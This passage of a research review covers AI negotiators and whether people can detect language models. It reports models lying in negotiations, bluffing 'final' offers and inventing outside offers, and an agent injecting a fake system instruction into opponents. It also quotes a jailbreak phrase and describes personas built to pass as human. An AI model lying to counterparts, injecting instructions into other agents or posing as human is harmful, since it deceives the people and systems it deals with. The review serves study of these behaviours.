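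Without scaffolding, Gemini 3 Pro made about 40 false statements per 100 messages, GPT-5.2 made 34, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 32, GPT-5 made 23 and Grok-4 made 11. Several models made false statements much more often when they negotiated only over price. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 23 per 100 messages in negotiations over several issues to 50 in those over price alone, and the rate for o4-mini-high rose from 6 to 47. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because arguments about price rest on claims the other side can't check, such as costs or other quotes. This doesn't fit every model, since the rate for Gemini 3 Pro fell from 48 to 24.

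Lying was associated with slightly better results. In deals over several issues, a one-standard-deviation increase in a side's lie rate relative to its opponent's went with about 1.9 percentage points more of the surplus. A similar increase in reputation, which GPT-5.2 rated from the transcripts, went with 1.8 points less. These correlations don't show that lying improved the results, because a model might bluff more in negotiations that already favour it.

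The counts are also approximate. Two people checked 96 transcripts, and GPT-5's counts had a correlation of 0.76 with the average of theirs, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The two people's counts had a correlation of 0.64 with each other, so they often disagreed about what was a lie. The rates come from negotiations between models, so they don't show how often GPT-5 misled the students or whether people would have been more honest.

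### Human retailers and AI suppliers

Supply contracts are a natural use for AI negotiators because a large company may have thousands of suppliers and no time to bargain with most of them. *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025) reports that procurement professionals already use the first such systems for less critical purchases. In the experiment by Chen and Huang (2026) mentioned earlier, human retailers negotiated with language models acting as suppliers. Unlike *PieArena*, this experiment included a comparison in which both the retailers and the suppliers were human.

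According to Liang and Xu, the AI suppliers reproduced many of the patterns of bargaining between people, but they bargained stably only with outside guidance about their reservation profit, the least profit they should accept. This problem may be mostly limited to weaker models. When Liang and Xu had nine language models negotiate supply contracts with each other, the least capable group agreed to contracts that lost one side money in 19.2% of negotiations, although their instructions ruled this out. The middle group did so in 0.6% of negotiations, and the most capable group never did. A person who bargains with a cheap, older model may get a very good deal because the model miscalculates.

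In some of these negotiations, the models could exchange only numbers, which shifted the split towards the buyer or the seller, depending on the model. When GPT-5-mini played both sides, the buyer's share of the surplus rose from 41.9% with messages to 51.3% without them. With Google's larger models, the seller's share rose instead.

### When each kind plays only its own kind

Some experiments compare people with language models without having the two negotiate with each other. For *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recruited 216 people in the United States to play a game of trading coloured chips in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 0.50 dollars to everyone, while each player had private values of between 0.10 and 1 dollar for the other colours. Players took turns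 proposing trades, such as three green chips for two blue ones, until each had made three proposals. They could not discuss the proposals. Each person played two games and was paid, in real money, the value they had gained in one of them.

Qian and colleagues then repeated the games, with the same chips and values, using groups of only language models or only Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent is a program written for this game. It keeps a list of the values the other players might have, removes those that don't fit their decisions, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain.

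In the three-colour version of the game, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and language models up to 62%. GPT-4o did about as well as people overall, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. The Bayesian agents reached between 74% and 80% across the versions of the game.

The people and the language models reached similar totals in different ways. The models proposed trades that left a lot for the other player, and other models usually accepted. People proposed trades that looked fairer, but other people refused them more often. The Bayesian agents made selfish proposals that often failed, yet they still gained the most. *LLM Rationalis?*, by Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, also looks at how the negotiators bargain, comparing people with four language models on when they make concessions and how rigidly they stick to their offers.

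The similar totals don't mean that a person and a language model would do equally well against each other. Suppose a blue chip is worth 0.90 dollars to one player and 0.20 to another, so a trade creates a gain of 0.70. People propose prices that split the gain evenly, at 0.35 each, while models propose prices that give them 0.15 and the other side 0.55. If everyone accepts every offer and proposes half of the time, both people and models average 0.35 per trade among themselves, but when a person trades with a model, the person averages 0.45 and the model 0.25.

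| Who plays whom | Gain when proposing | Gain when responding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person against person | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Model against model | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Person against model | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Model against person | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

In this invented example, people trading with people earn exactly as much as models trading with models, because a generous model gets back from other models what it gives away. When a person trades with a model, the person earns almost twice as much as the model. The result could be different with real players, for example if people refused more of the trades or the model adapted to them. But how people and models would do against each other can't be learned from groups made up of only one kind. The same limit applies to the pairs of identical models in SnyderMed, whose success may partly depend on having a partner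 that reasons as they do.

### Which AI is on the other side

Who gets the better deal also varies between language models. In Liang and Xu's experiment, when models from the same company negotiated with each other, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models, although the instructions were the same. When the most capable Qwen model sold to the best models of the other two companies, it kept only 27% of the surplus.

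The students in *PieArena* faced an unusually strong opponent in GPT-5. Without scaffolding, it was clearly the best of the 13 models that haggled over the price in Service Quote, taking 63% of the surplus on average, compared with 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That left its opponents with 37%, somewhat less than the 42% that students got from GPT-5 without scaffolding in the property sale. This suggests that the students might have done considerably better against a weaker model, but it doesn't show that they were better negotiators than the other models, because the cases and roles differ.

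This variety may partly explain why Vaccaro and Curhan describe the evidence as mixed. Some studies they cite find strong similarities between negotiations among people, among AI agents, and between people and AI agents, while others find important differences.

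## Experiments that vary the tactics: opening offers, concessions and tone

A company that uses a language model to negotiate can change its tactics by editing a few lines of the model's instructions, telling it to open high or low, concede quickly or slowly, and be friendly or tough. Researchers have tested some of these tactics on people, but more often they have language models use them on each other, which is cheaper but produces results that are harder to interpret.

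### How an opening offer moves the price

Making the first offer usually helps in negotiations between people. In three experiments in Galinsky and Mussweiler's *First offers as anchors* (2001), whichever side opened, buyer or seller, got the better outcome, and the first offer strongly predicted the final price. The advantage disappeared when the other side focused on information that contradicted the offer, such as the opener's alternatives or reservation price.

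One explanation is that the opening number affects what people notice. According to HBS Working Knowledge's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, a high list price led real estate agents to notice a house's spacious rooms or new roof and overlook its small yard, while a low number led mechanics to notice a car's worn belts rather than its low mileage. The Program on Negotiation's *Making the first move* says the effect is strongest when people are unsure what something is worth. Columbia Business School's *Surprising secret behind negotiating win* says going first works best for a well-informed negotiator, such as a retailer with years of sales data rather than a customer who buys one sofa a decade.

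The piano sale from the first section shows how this works in numbers. The seller won't go below 400 and the buyer won't go above 500. The seller asks for 520, the buyer offers 420, and they then move 10 at a time: 510, 430, 500, 440, 490, 450, 480, 460. The seller comes down to 470 and the buyer accepts. More generally, if *S* and *B* are the opening offers, and the seller gives up *c*ₛ for every *c*ᵦ that the buyer gives up, they meet at about

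price = *B* + (*S* − *B*) × *c*ᵦ / (*c*ₛ + *c*ᵦ).

| Seller opens | Buyer replies | Seller's concessions | Price | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 420 | Same size as the buyer's | 470 | 0.70 |
| 560 | 420 | Same size as the buyer's | 490 | 0.90 |
| 560 | 430 | Same size as the buyer's | 495 | 0.95 |
| 560 | 420 | Twice the buyer's | 467 | 0.67 |

Opening at 560 instead of 520 adds 20 to the price even if the buyer's reply stays the same, because two people who concede equally meet halfway. That part is just arithmetic. The psychological part is that the higher number may also lead the buyer to reply with 430 instead of 420, which adds another 5. But a seller who opens high and then concedes twice as fast as the buyer does worse than one who opened at 520 and kept pace. Opening too high is also risky. From 600, the halfway point would be 510, which is more than the buyer will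 pay, and the buyer may leave before finding out that the seller would take less. (The advantage of moving first in the Osaka game had a different source, the cost of delay.)

The formula leaves out timing, which matters because each side guesses the other's limit from its concessions. For example, two sellers might both be willing to go as low as 400. The one who drops from 560 to 530, 515 and 510 seems close to their limit, while the one who drops from 560 to 530 and then 500 seems likely to drop another 30.

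### When the price looks like information

People may also make concessions to an AI because they think it knows the market. *Bargaining with algorithms* (Shen and Jin, 2024) reports five studies of negotiations between businesses, between consumers, and between businesses and consumers. People adjusted their counteroffers less when bargaining with an algorithm than with a human, because they believed the algorithm was precise and had comprehensive market information. This explanation implies that their counteroffers stayed closer to the price the algorithm had proposed.

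That looks like anchoring, but it has a different cause. People cling to an anchor even when it is a completely arbitrary number, and they adjust too little from it, as *Winning a battle but losing the war* (2014) explains. In Shen and Jin's account, people move towards the algorithm's price because they take it as evidence of what the item is worth. For example, a buyer might think that a used bicycle is worth 300 and then hear a price of 400. If the buyer gives the seller's price a weight of *w*, the new estimate is

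(1 − *w*) × 300 + *w* × 400.

The estimate rises to 320 with a weight of 0.2 for a human seller, and to 340 with a weight of 0.4 for an algorithm. Giving an algorithm more weight is reasonable if it has better data and reports it honestly. But a shop's algorithm works for the shop, and can also use good data to estimate the most a customer will pay.

The two explanations predict different responses to a warning. Telling buyers that an algorithm makes mistakes should reduce their trust in its price, but it should barely change the influence of an anchor they never thought was accurate. Shen and Jin found that casting doubt on AI's infallibility weakened the effect. They also found that the effect was stronger among people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds. Their conclusions concern algorithms in general, whereas a language model can also explain its price, which might make the price more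 convincing or give a sceptical buyer reasons to dispute it.

### A competitive chatbot and a collaborative one

Herold and colleagues tested how a negotiator's overall approach affects people. They ran two laboratory experiments with undergraduate business students and one online experiment with professional negotiators. Participants played suppliers, and a chatbot based on ChatGPT played the buyer, instructed to be either competitive or collaborative.

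The competitive chatbot won larger price discounts and better payment terms, and it finished sooner. Suppliers trusted the collaborative chatbot more, were more satisfied with the outcome and were more eager to deal with it again. Suppliers' language was more like the chatbot's when the chatbot was competitive. Herold and colleagues take this as a sign that suppliers answered insistent and intimidating language in kind, though they still gave larger discounts.

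Both chatbots ran on the same technology, so the experiments show that instructions matter, but not whether the suppliers would have done better against a human buyer. They also don't show which part of the competitive approach produced the larger discounts. A tough negotiator can open low, concede slowly and use harsh language, and any of these could have an effect. To measure the effect of anchoring alone, researchers would need a chatbot that randomly opens at one of several prices and otherwise behaves the same.

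Research on people suggests that tone has no fixed effect on price. Vaccaro and Curhan cite an experiment by Jeong and colleagues in which warm communication led to worse financial results in bargaining over a fixed sum, and one by Kopelman and colleagues in which deliberately showing positive emotion won more deals and more concessions. Anger won concessions in experiments by Sinaceur and Tiedens, but only from people with poor alternatives. Negotiators who moved from positive to negative emotion gained larger concessions than those who were negative throughout.

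Herold and colleagues compared non-critical items with bottleneck items, which are hard to source and so usually give the supplier more power. The finding about anger suggests that a supplier with more power should resist a competitive chatbot better, but they found no significant evidence that the type of item mattered. They conclude that chatbots can be effective in various settings. However, a non-significant result doesn't show that the type of item has no effect, and people in a simulation may feel less powerful than a real supplier who knows that the buyer's factory will stop without the part.

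The collaborative chatbot's advantages could be worth more than the discount. If a competitive approach saves a buyer an extra 2,000 dollars on a contract and replacing a supplier costs 15,000, the saving disappears when the approach raises the chance of losing the supplier by more than about 13 percentage points. *Winning a battle but losing the war* similarly warns that aggressive opening offers may damage a negotiator's reputation. It cites research by Tinsley and colleagues in which experienced negotiators made larger profits unless they had a reputation for fighting over every share of the gains. The suppliers in Herold's experiments only said how much they wanted to deal with the chatbot again, which is weaker evidence than whether real suppliers come back.

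### Final offers that aren't final

A negotiator can also claim to have no room left. In *Negotiating with LLMS* (2023), people haggled with a language model over a vehicle. In one exchange, the model rejected $12,000 as far below market value and called $34,000 its final offer, but then added that a deal might be possible if the other side came closer. Calling the offer "final" was therefore a bluff, or at least a mistake, and a buyer who took it literally would have stopped negotiating too early.

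About 60% of the negotiations ended in a deal, participants broke off about 20%, and in the rest one side proposed to stop and the other agreed. The model often wrote that it would continue only if the person conceded more. People who wanted to stop often said so without asking for a better offer, leaving the model to infer that one might change their minds. These transcripts show that language models set conditions for continuing, but measuring the effect would require randomly choosing which buyers receive them.

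### Language models also follow the opening price

These tactics can also affect an AI counterpart. For *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), Bianchi, Chia and colleagues had language models buy from and sell to each other. Deals that opened at a higher price tended to close at a higher price (rank correlation 0.716). Both buyers and sellers often proposed the midpoint between the last two offers, which alone would give the opening price a large influence. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) also finds that the first offer explains most of the variation in final prices between models.

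Opening and final offers can be highly correlated even if the opening offer didn't cause the result. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations, the correlation between the opening and final quantities was 0.911 when buyers made the first proposal. But there were two types of buyer, high and low, and the correlation was only 0.349 within one type and 0.310 within the other. The opening quantity accounted for 83% (the squared correlation) of the variation in the final quantity overall, but only 10% to 12% within a type. Buyers who want a large order would open with a large one and end up with a large one even without anchoring.

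Setting the opening price in advance avoids this problem. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) compared markets in which model sellers started from different prices, and higher starting prices generally led to higher final prices. The average price was even lower when the buyer made the first offer. Some model buyers also weakened their position by lowering an offer they had already made, which people rarely do.

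In a more complicated negotiation, the first price proposed can affect the final price more than the two sides' priorities do. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had the language model Qwen3-235B play both sides of a car sale with ten terms, including the price, delivery date and warranty. The two sides were randomly assigned how much to care about each term. Across 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price proposed and had little to do with how much either side cared about price.

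They attribute this to anchoring, but the experiment's design may have contributed. If a model didn't mention a term when it replied to an offer, the software carried over the value from that offer. A reply that dealt only with the warranty would therefore leave the price unchanged, and an early price could remain just because nobody challenged it. People can make the same mistake when they discuss a contract clause by clause, but the cause is inattention rather than a distorted estimate of value.

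Cosentino and colleagues also gave some models a ranked list of the other side's priorities. When only the seller had this list, the seller's average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. (A score of 0 is as good as walking away, and 1 is the ideal contract.) The sellers' written reasoning correctly identified the buyer's priorities, but the sellers mostly used this information to concede on those priorities without asking for enough in return.

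The buyers' gain is less impressive when failed negotiations are included, because the failure rate rose from 13% to 22%. If failures count as zero, the buyer's average hardly changes, from about 0.57 to 0.56, and the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31. Making both sides write down what they would give and ask for before each offer didn't make the deals more efficient. When both sides knew each other's priorities, the exercise raised the failure rate from 13% to 20%. The result for informed sellers recurred with a second model, DeepSeek-R1, but Cosentino and colleagues don't list the influence of the opening price among the findings that recurred.

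### How people and small models concede

*LLM Rationalis?*, by Shah and colleagues, compares the concessions that people and language models make when negotiating the sale of a house. The seller wouldn't accept less than 225,000 dollars and the buyer wouldn't pay more than 235,000. The human results came from an earlier experiment in which people negotiated with each other. Shah and colleagues had four small OpenAI models each play both sides 100 times.

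To describe the timing of concessions, they fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

offer at turn *x* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*).

Here *d* is the middle of the curve, *b* is half the total movement, *a* is how suddenly the movement happens and *c* helps to set when it happens. The offers change fastest during a stretch of about 1.32/|*a*| turns, so in a negotiation of *T* turns, the "concession-rigidity index" is

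CRI = 1 − 1.32 / (|*a*|*T*).

If *a* is 0.8 and the negotiation lasts 5.6 turns, the fast stretch takes 1.65 turns and the index is 0.71. A value near 1 means a side made most of its concessions in a short burst, and a value near 0 means it conceded steadily. Because the index measures the timing of concessions and not their size, someone who gives up 100 dollars at every turn scores low on "rigidity" despite conceding very little.

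| Negotiators | Median price | Seller's share at that price | Buyer's CRI | Seller's CRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% | 0.01 | 0.58 |

People typically split the surplus evenly, while two of the models typically sold at the seller's minimum. The model sellers timed their concessions much as human sellers did, but the model buyers conceded far more steadily than human buyers. People relied on active listening and questions about the other side's needs in 30% of cases, compared with less than 5% for the models. People invented an outside offer in 3% of cases, and o4-mini did so in 7%.

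One weakness of the comparison is that it fits curves with four parameters to negotiations of only five or six turns. Another is that the paper defines the "anchor" in one place as a side's initial offer and in another as *d*, the middle of the curve. The reported values must be the middle, because the human buyers' anchor is $230,500 and the sellers' is $229,500, and buyers don't open above the seller's price. The values are therefore weak evidence about opening offers.

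The models' instructions may also explain some of their behaviour. The buyer prompts printed in the paper, which come from a related set of scenarios, give 225,000 dollars as the target price, so a model buyer that sticks to that number may be following its instructions. It is harder to explain in this way why the model sellers accepted a price that gave them no gain.

In the related scenarios, Shah and colleagues changed how urgently each side needed a deal and how good its alternatives were. When GPT-4.1-nano had details of the house, it settled at a median of 235,000 dollars whether the buyer was in a strong or a weak position. GPT-4o-mini settled at 225,000 in all six scenarios. This suggests that bargaining power had little effect on how these models negotiated, but no people took part, so it isn't known how much better they would have done. Shah and colleagues also say that better models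 don't negotiate better, but they tested only four small models, and GPT-5 took 60% of the surplus from business students in the property sale.

### Warm and dominant agents

The largest test of tone was a competition at MIT. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) invited 278 people to write instructions for AI negotiators. The negotiators bargained with each other 180,098 times over a chair's price, a rental contract and a job. GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and firmness).

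Warm agents earned more overall than cold agents because they reached more deals, but they earned fewer points in the deals they completed. Dominant agents earned more than submissive ones in completed deals.

The two qualities can go together. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "Therapist 2.0", which was instructed to build rapport above all and to use what it learned to get as much value as possible. It did well on both deals and price. Other agents routinely walked away from "The Art of the Deal", which was told to be ruthless. But the competitors chose how warm to make their agents, and those who chose warmth may also have written better instructions in other respects.

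### What negotiations between models suggest about people

Experiments with people produced some similar results. Herold's competitive chatbot got better terms from human suppliers, as dominant agents did in completed deals at MIT. People also walked away from Facebook's toughest program much more often than from its imitator, as the MIT agents did from ruthless opponents. It is therefore plausible that tough negotiators get better terms when they reach a deal but are less likely to reach one, whether the other side is a person or a model.

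Other results don't carry over to people. One of the MIT agents that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", sent its opponents a fake system instruction to list their offers from opening to best and final, and promised that it wouldn't see the answers. Few people would be fooled by that. Vaccaro says in the MIT Sloan article that what works against an AI is not the same as what works against a human. The ratings of the other side's satisfaction also came from AI agents, and in a validation test they correlated with human ratings at only 0.576.

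People and models both end up near the opening price, but possibly for different reasons. A person may be unsure what a car is worth, while a model may just split the difference or leave a term unchanged. A method that reduces anchoring in people may therefore not work for models. In *First offers as anchors*, people avoided the effect by thinking about the other side's alternatives. Cosentino's sellers did worse when they knew more about the buyer, although that information covered the buyer's priorities rather than its alternatives.

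Vaccaro and Curhan suggest using large experiments between models to find promising tactics, then smaller ones with people to see where the results differ. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) has a design that would suit this approach. A model seller negotiates with a model buyer under three conditions: the seller gets no special instructions, the seller is told to use anchoring, or the seller is told to use anchoring and the buyer is warned about it. Replacing the model buyer with a person would test whether a language model can anchor people and whether a warning protects them.

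## Whether people can tell they are conversing with a language model

Many of the participants described so far knew they were dealing with an AI. Others, as in Facebook's *Deal or No Deal?*, thought they were dealing with a person because the researchers told them so. These experiments depend on participants believing this, since anyone who suspects a machine may bargain as people do with machines.

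How often people detect an AI depends on what they are doing. An interrogator questions a partner to find out whether it is an AI. A reader judges a finished text or transcript and can't ask questions. A customer disputing a phone bill may notice odd replies but is thinking about the bill. Most of the research is on interrogators, who know that an AI may be present, so it doesn't show how often customers would notice one.

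### What 50% means in a Turing test

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of whether people can tell a machine from a human in conversation. In his three-party version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to pass as the human, and then decides which is which. Many researchers use a simpler two-party version, in which the interrogator talks to one partner and answers "human" or "AI".

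In the three-party test, interrogators who guess at random pick the machine as the human half of the time, so a 50% rate means they can't distinguish it from the person. In the two-party test, 50% only means that half of the interrogators who met the machine answered "human". They can clearly tell the difference if they give the same answer for 90% of real people, but not if they give it for 50%.

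Some discussions of the Turing test use a pass mark of 30%, because Turing predicted that by 2000 an average interrogator would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning. According to *Who are you?* (2026), this prediction was not part of his criterion.

### How a habit of answering "human" hides ability

An interrogator's verdicts depend on the ability to tell AIs from people, but also on how readily the interrogator suspects an AI. Two rates are needed to separate these. The hit rate is the share of AI partners that the interrogator calls an AI, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human partners that the interrogator calls an AI. The sensitivity index combines them:

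d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d' of 0 means the interrogator cannot tell AIs from people, and a d' above 3 means the interrogator makes almost no mistakes. A negative d' means the interrogator suspects people of being AIs more often than they suspect actual AIs.

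Suppose three interrogators each talk to 100 AIs and 100 people:

| Interrogator | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | AIs that pass as human | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 40% | 10% | 60% | 1.03 |
| Balanced | 70% | 30% | 30% | 1.05 |
| Guessing | 40% | 40% | 60% | 0 |

The trusting interrogator suspects 40% of the AIs but only 10% of the people, and is about as good at telling them apart as the balanced interrogator. The pass rate alone doesn't show this, because the trusting and guessing interrogators both let 60% of the AIs pass.

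### GPT-4 in a two-party test

This problem affects one of the best-known results. For *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About 100 acted as human partners. The rest were interrogators, who each had one five-minute conversation with a person, GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5 or ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that finds keywords in a message and turns them into a reply. ELIZA served as a baseline, because an interrogator who takes it for a person would probably take anything for a person.

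GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were told to play a young person who writes briefly, uses slang, makes occasional spelling mistakes and doesn't take the game very seriously. The last column below applies the formula to the published percentages, using the false-alarm rate of 33% from the human partners.

| Partner | Interrogators who answered "human" | Hit rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 67% | – | – |
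| GPT-4 | 54% | 46% | 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 50% | 0.44 |
| ELIZA | 22% | 78% | 1.21 |

Jones and Bergen concluded that people were no better than chance at identifying GPT-4, because interrogators judged it human 54% of the time, which was not significantly different from 50%. But interrogators judged real people human significantly more often than they did GPT-4 (p = 0.017), so they had a slight ability to tell the two apart. With a d' of 0.34, an interrogator with no bias toward either answer would be right about 57% of the time. The published version of *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* says more cautiously that GPT-4 passed only "on some interpretations".

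A much larger two-party test found the same tendency to guess "human". In *Who are you?*, more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or one of several language models. They guessed correctly in 68% of all games but in only 60% of games against an AI, so they must have recognised people more often than AIs.

### A direct comparison with a person

The three-party test removes this bias, because exactly one of the two partners is human. It also makes the interrogator's task easier, because the two can be compared. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection, an interrogator with sensitivity d' picks the right partner with probability Φ(d'/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. A d' of 0.34 would give about 60%, so interrogators would mistake the AI for the human in about 40% of games. By this estimate, GPT-4 would have fallen short of 50% in the three-party test.

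Later models did better. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human in 73% of games. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), reports separate results for 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific. They played 1,023 games of up to five minutes, with a median of eight messages per game. Each person was an interrogator in four games and a human partner in four. The new persona was again young and fond of slang, but also introverted and familiar with internet culture. Models without a persona were told only that they were in a Turing test and should pass as human, along with some background such as recent news.

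| AI in the game | Chosen as human by students | By Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. If they had seen no difference between it and a person, they would have chosen it half of the time, so they noticed something and drew the wrong conclusion from it. GPT-4.5's persona apparently fitted their idea of a person better than the actual people did. Those people were students and paid volunteers chatting with a stranger for a few minutes, and some may not have tried very hard. Interrogators might have chosen GPT-4.5 less often if the people had been lively or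 well prepared.

LLaMa's result with the students is less certain. Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if the share of games in which it is judged human is not significantly below 50%, while ELIZA's share is. LLaMa met that standard with 45% of 108 games, but a rough 95% interval runs from 36% to 55%, so the students might have been somewhat better than chance at spotting it. They also did better than the Prolific participants against every other AI. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests that the students had more in common with each other, such as knowledge of the campus, which they could use to test a partner.

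### Longer conversations

Five minutes is short for a negotiation, so Jones and Bergen ran another experiment with 15-minute games and 205 people from Prolific. The median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they used GPT-5. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17% (Dolan, 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*).

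These results can't show whether GPT-5 is easier to detect than GPT-4.5, because the length of the games changed along with the model. The results for LLaMa are a better test of whether extra time helps. Prolific participants chose it as the human in 65% of the five-minute games and 56% of the 15-minute games. This suggests that extra time helped, but the margin of error for the difference is about 12 percentage points if the 396 long games were split evenly among the three programs, so time may have made no difference. Within the five-minute experiments, interrogators were more accurate against LLaMa in longer games, but game length had no significant effect across all the AIs.

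Experiments in which people read finished conversations don't show that longer ones are consistently easier to judge. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people tried to distinguish human group discussions from ones written by a language model. The number of posts had no significant effect on their accuracy, which was close to chance for threads of 16 posts, perhaps because they lost focus. A longer conversation gives an AI more chances to make a mistake, but also more chances to establish a believable character.

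### Which questions work

Interrogators mostly made small talk. In the three-party experiments, they asked about daily life or personal details in 61% of games, and about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

The less common approaches worked better. Interrogators were most accurate when they wrote something bizarre, such as random keystrokes, or tried a jailbreak. A jailbreak is a message designed to make a model abandon its instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen point out that models have learned from a great deal of writing about experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

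In the 2024 experiment, by contrast, interrogators who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, close to the 78% for those who asked about logic or maths. The newer models may be better at describing experiences, although the move to a three-party test could also have changed the results. Interrogators who accused their partner of being an AI were right 80% of the time, but they may have done so because they had already worked it out. Nobody assigned questions at random, so good interrogators may have preferred certain questions.

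When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned linguistic style, such as a typo, and the flow of the conversation. They were most accurate when they cited how their partner handled questions, for example by always asking one back, or their partner's lack of knowledge. Answering a difficult question well can therefore reveal that a partner is an AI, so to be convincing, an AI has to pretend not to know things.

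### Voice

People seem to detect AI voices more easily than AI text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judged 86.7% of the human speakers in English dialogues to be human, but only 25.9% of the responses from GPT-4o's speech system. This gives a d' of about 1.8, much higher than for GPT-4 in the two-party text test. In Chinese, the figures were 70.0% and 23.0%, a d' of about 1.3. Nari-TTS, the most convincing program in English, was judged human only 37.8% of the time. Dialogue length had no clear effect here either.

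An AI that passes as human in text could still fail in speech, where it must also produce convincing pauses, intonation and breathing. But the text and voice experiments used different models, instructions and judges, which may explain some of the gap between their results.

### Reading what others have written

*Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) compared interrogators, who chose the questions, with readers, who only saw the transcripts. Both groups were students from the same university. In 616 two-party games, interrogators were right about 60% of the AIs and 71% of the people. Another 50 students each read 50 of the transcripts, and were right about 53% of the AIs and 73% of the people. The d', which measures how well each group told AIs from people, was 0.81 for interrogators and 0.69 for readers, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Interrogators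 apparently gained little from asking their own questions, possibly because many of their questions were easy for an AI to answer.

These averages combine personas with very different results. Readers took GPT-4o for a person 30% of the time when it had only minimal instructions, 64% when it was sarcastic and moody, and 84% when it wrote informally with spelling and grammar mistakes. They judged real people to be human only 73% of the time. Readers of the same transcript disagreed in 32% of cases. They didn't improve over the 50 transcripts, though nobody told them which answers were right.

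The transcripts contain clues that people miss. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) had software pick the human in each of 557 pairs of conversations from the three-party experiments.

| Judge | All pairs | AI without persona | AI with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original interrogators | 55% | 69% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPTZero | 89% | Little difference | Little difference |

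The persona misled the people and Claude Opus 4.6 but hardly affected GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on statistical patterns such as how predictable each word is. A simple classifier that used only word frequencies was right 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, so the remaining traces of the language model seem to lie in how words follow each other. A person can't calculate those patterns during a conversation.

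GPTZero was right only 59% of the time against ELIZA, because ELIZA's text doesn't resemble a language model's. Most people and both of the best language models recognised ELIZA easily. GPTZero also benefited from having a human conversation for comparison. Its accuracy was 77% when it judged one transcript at a time, as it would have to for a customer checking a single chat.

### Why experts do so much better

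In an early study of written text, *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2023), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman found that people could not reliably identify AI-written profiles. Participants took first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human author, but a language model can easily produce all three.

Some people are much better than others at recognizing a language model's writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid nine freelancers to judge 60 articles, half written by people and half by GPT-4o from the same titles and subtitles. Five of the freelancers often used language models for writing or editing, and the other four never used them or didn't use them for writing.

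| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four non-experts | 57% | 52% | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| Five experts | 93% | 3% | 3.3 | 4.4 |

The non-experts were almost as confident as the experts, although their accuracy was close to chance. Non-experts suspected any unusual word, while experts knew the particular words that language models overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial". Non-experts expected people to write more grammatically than an AI, when people actually made more mistakes. They also took a neutral tone as a sign of AI, which led them to suspect ordinary journalism. Experts also looked at structure, such as whether an article had a vague, optimistic ending. They noticed that reporters keep writing "says", while an AI varies the verb with alternatives such as "notes" and "explains".

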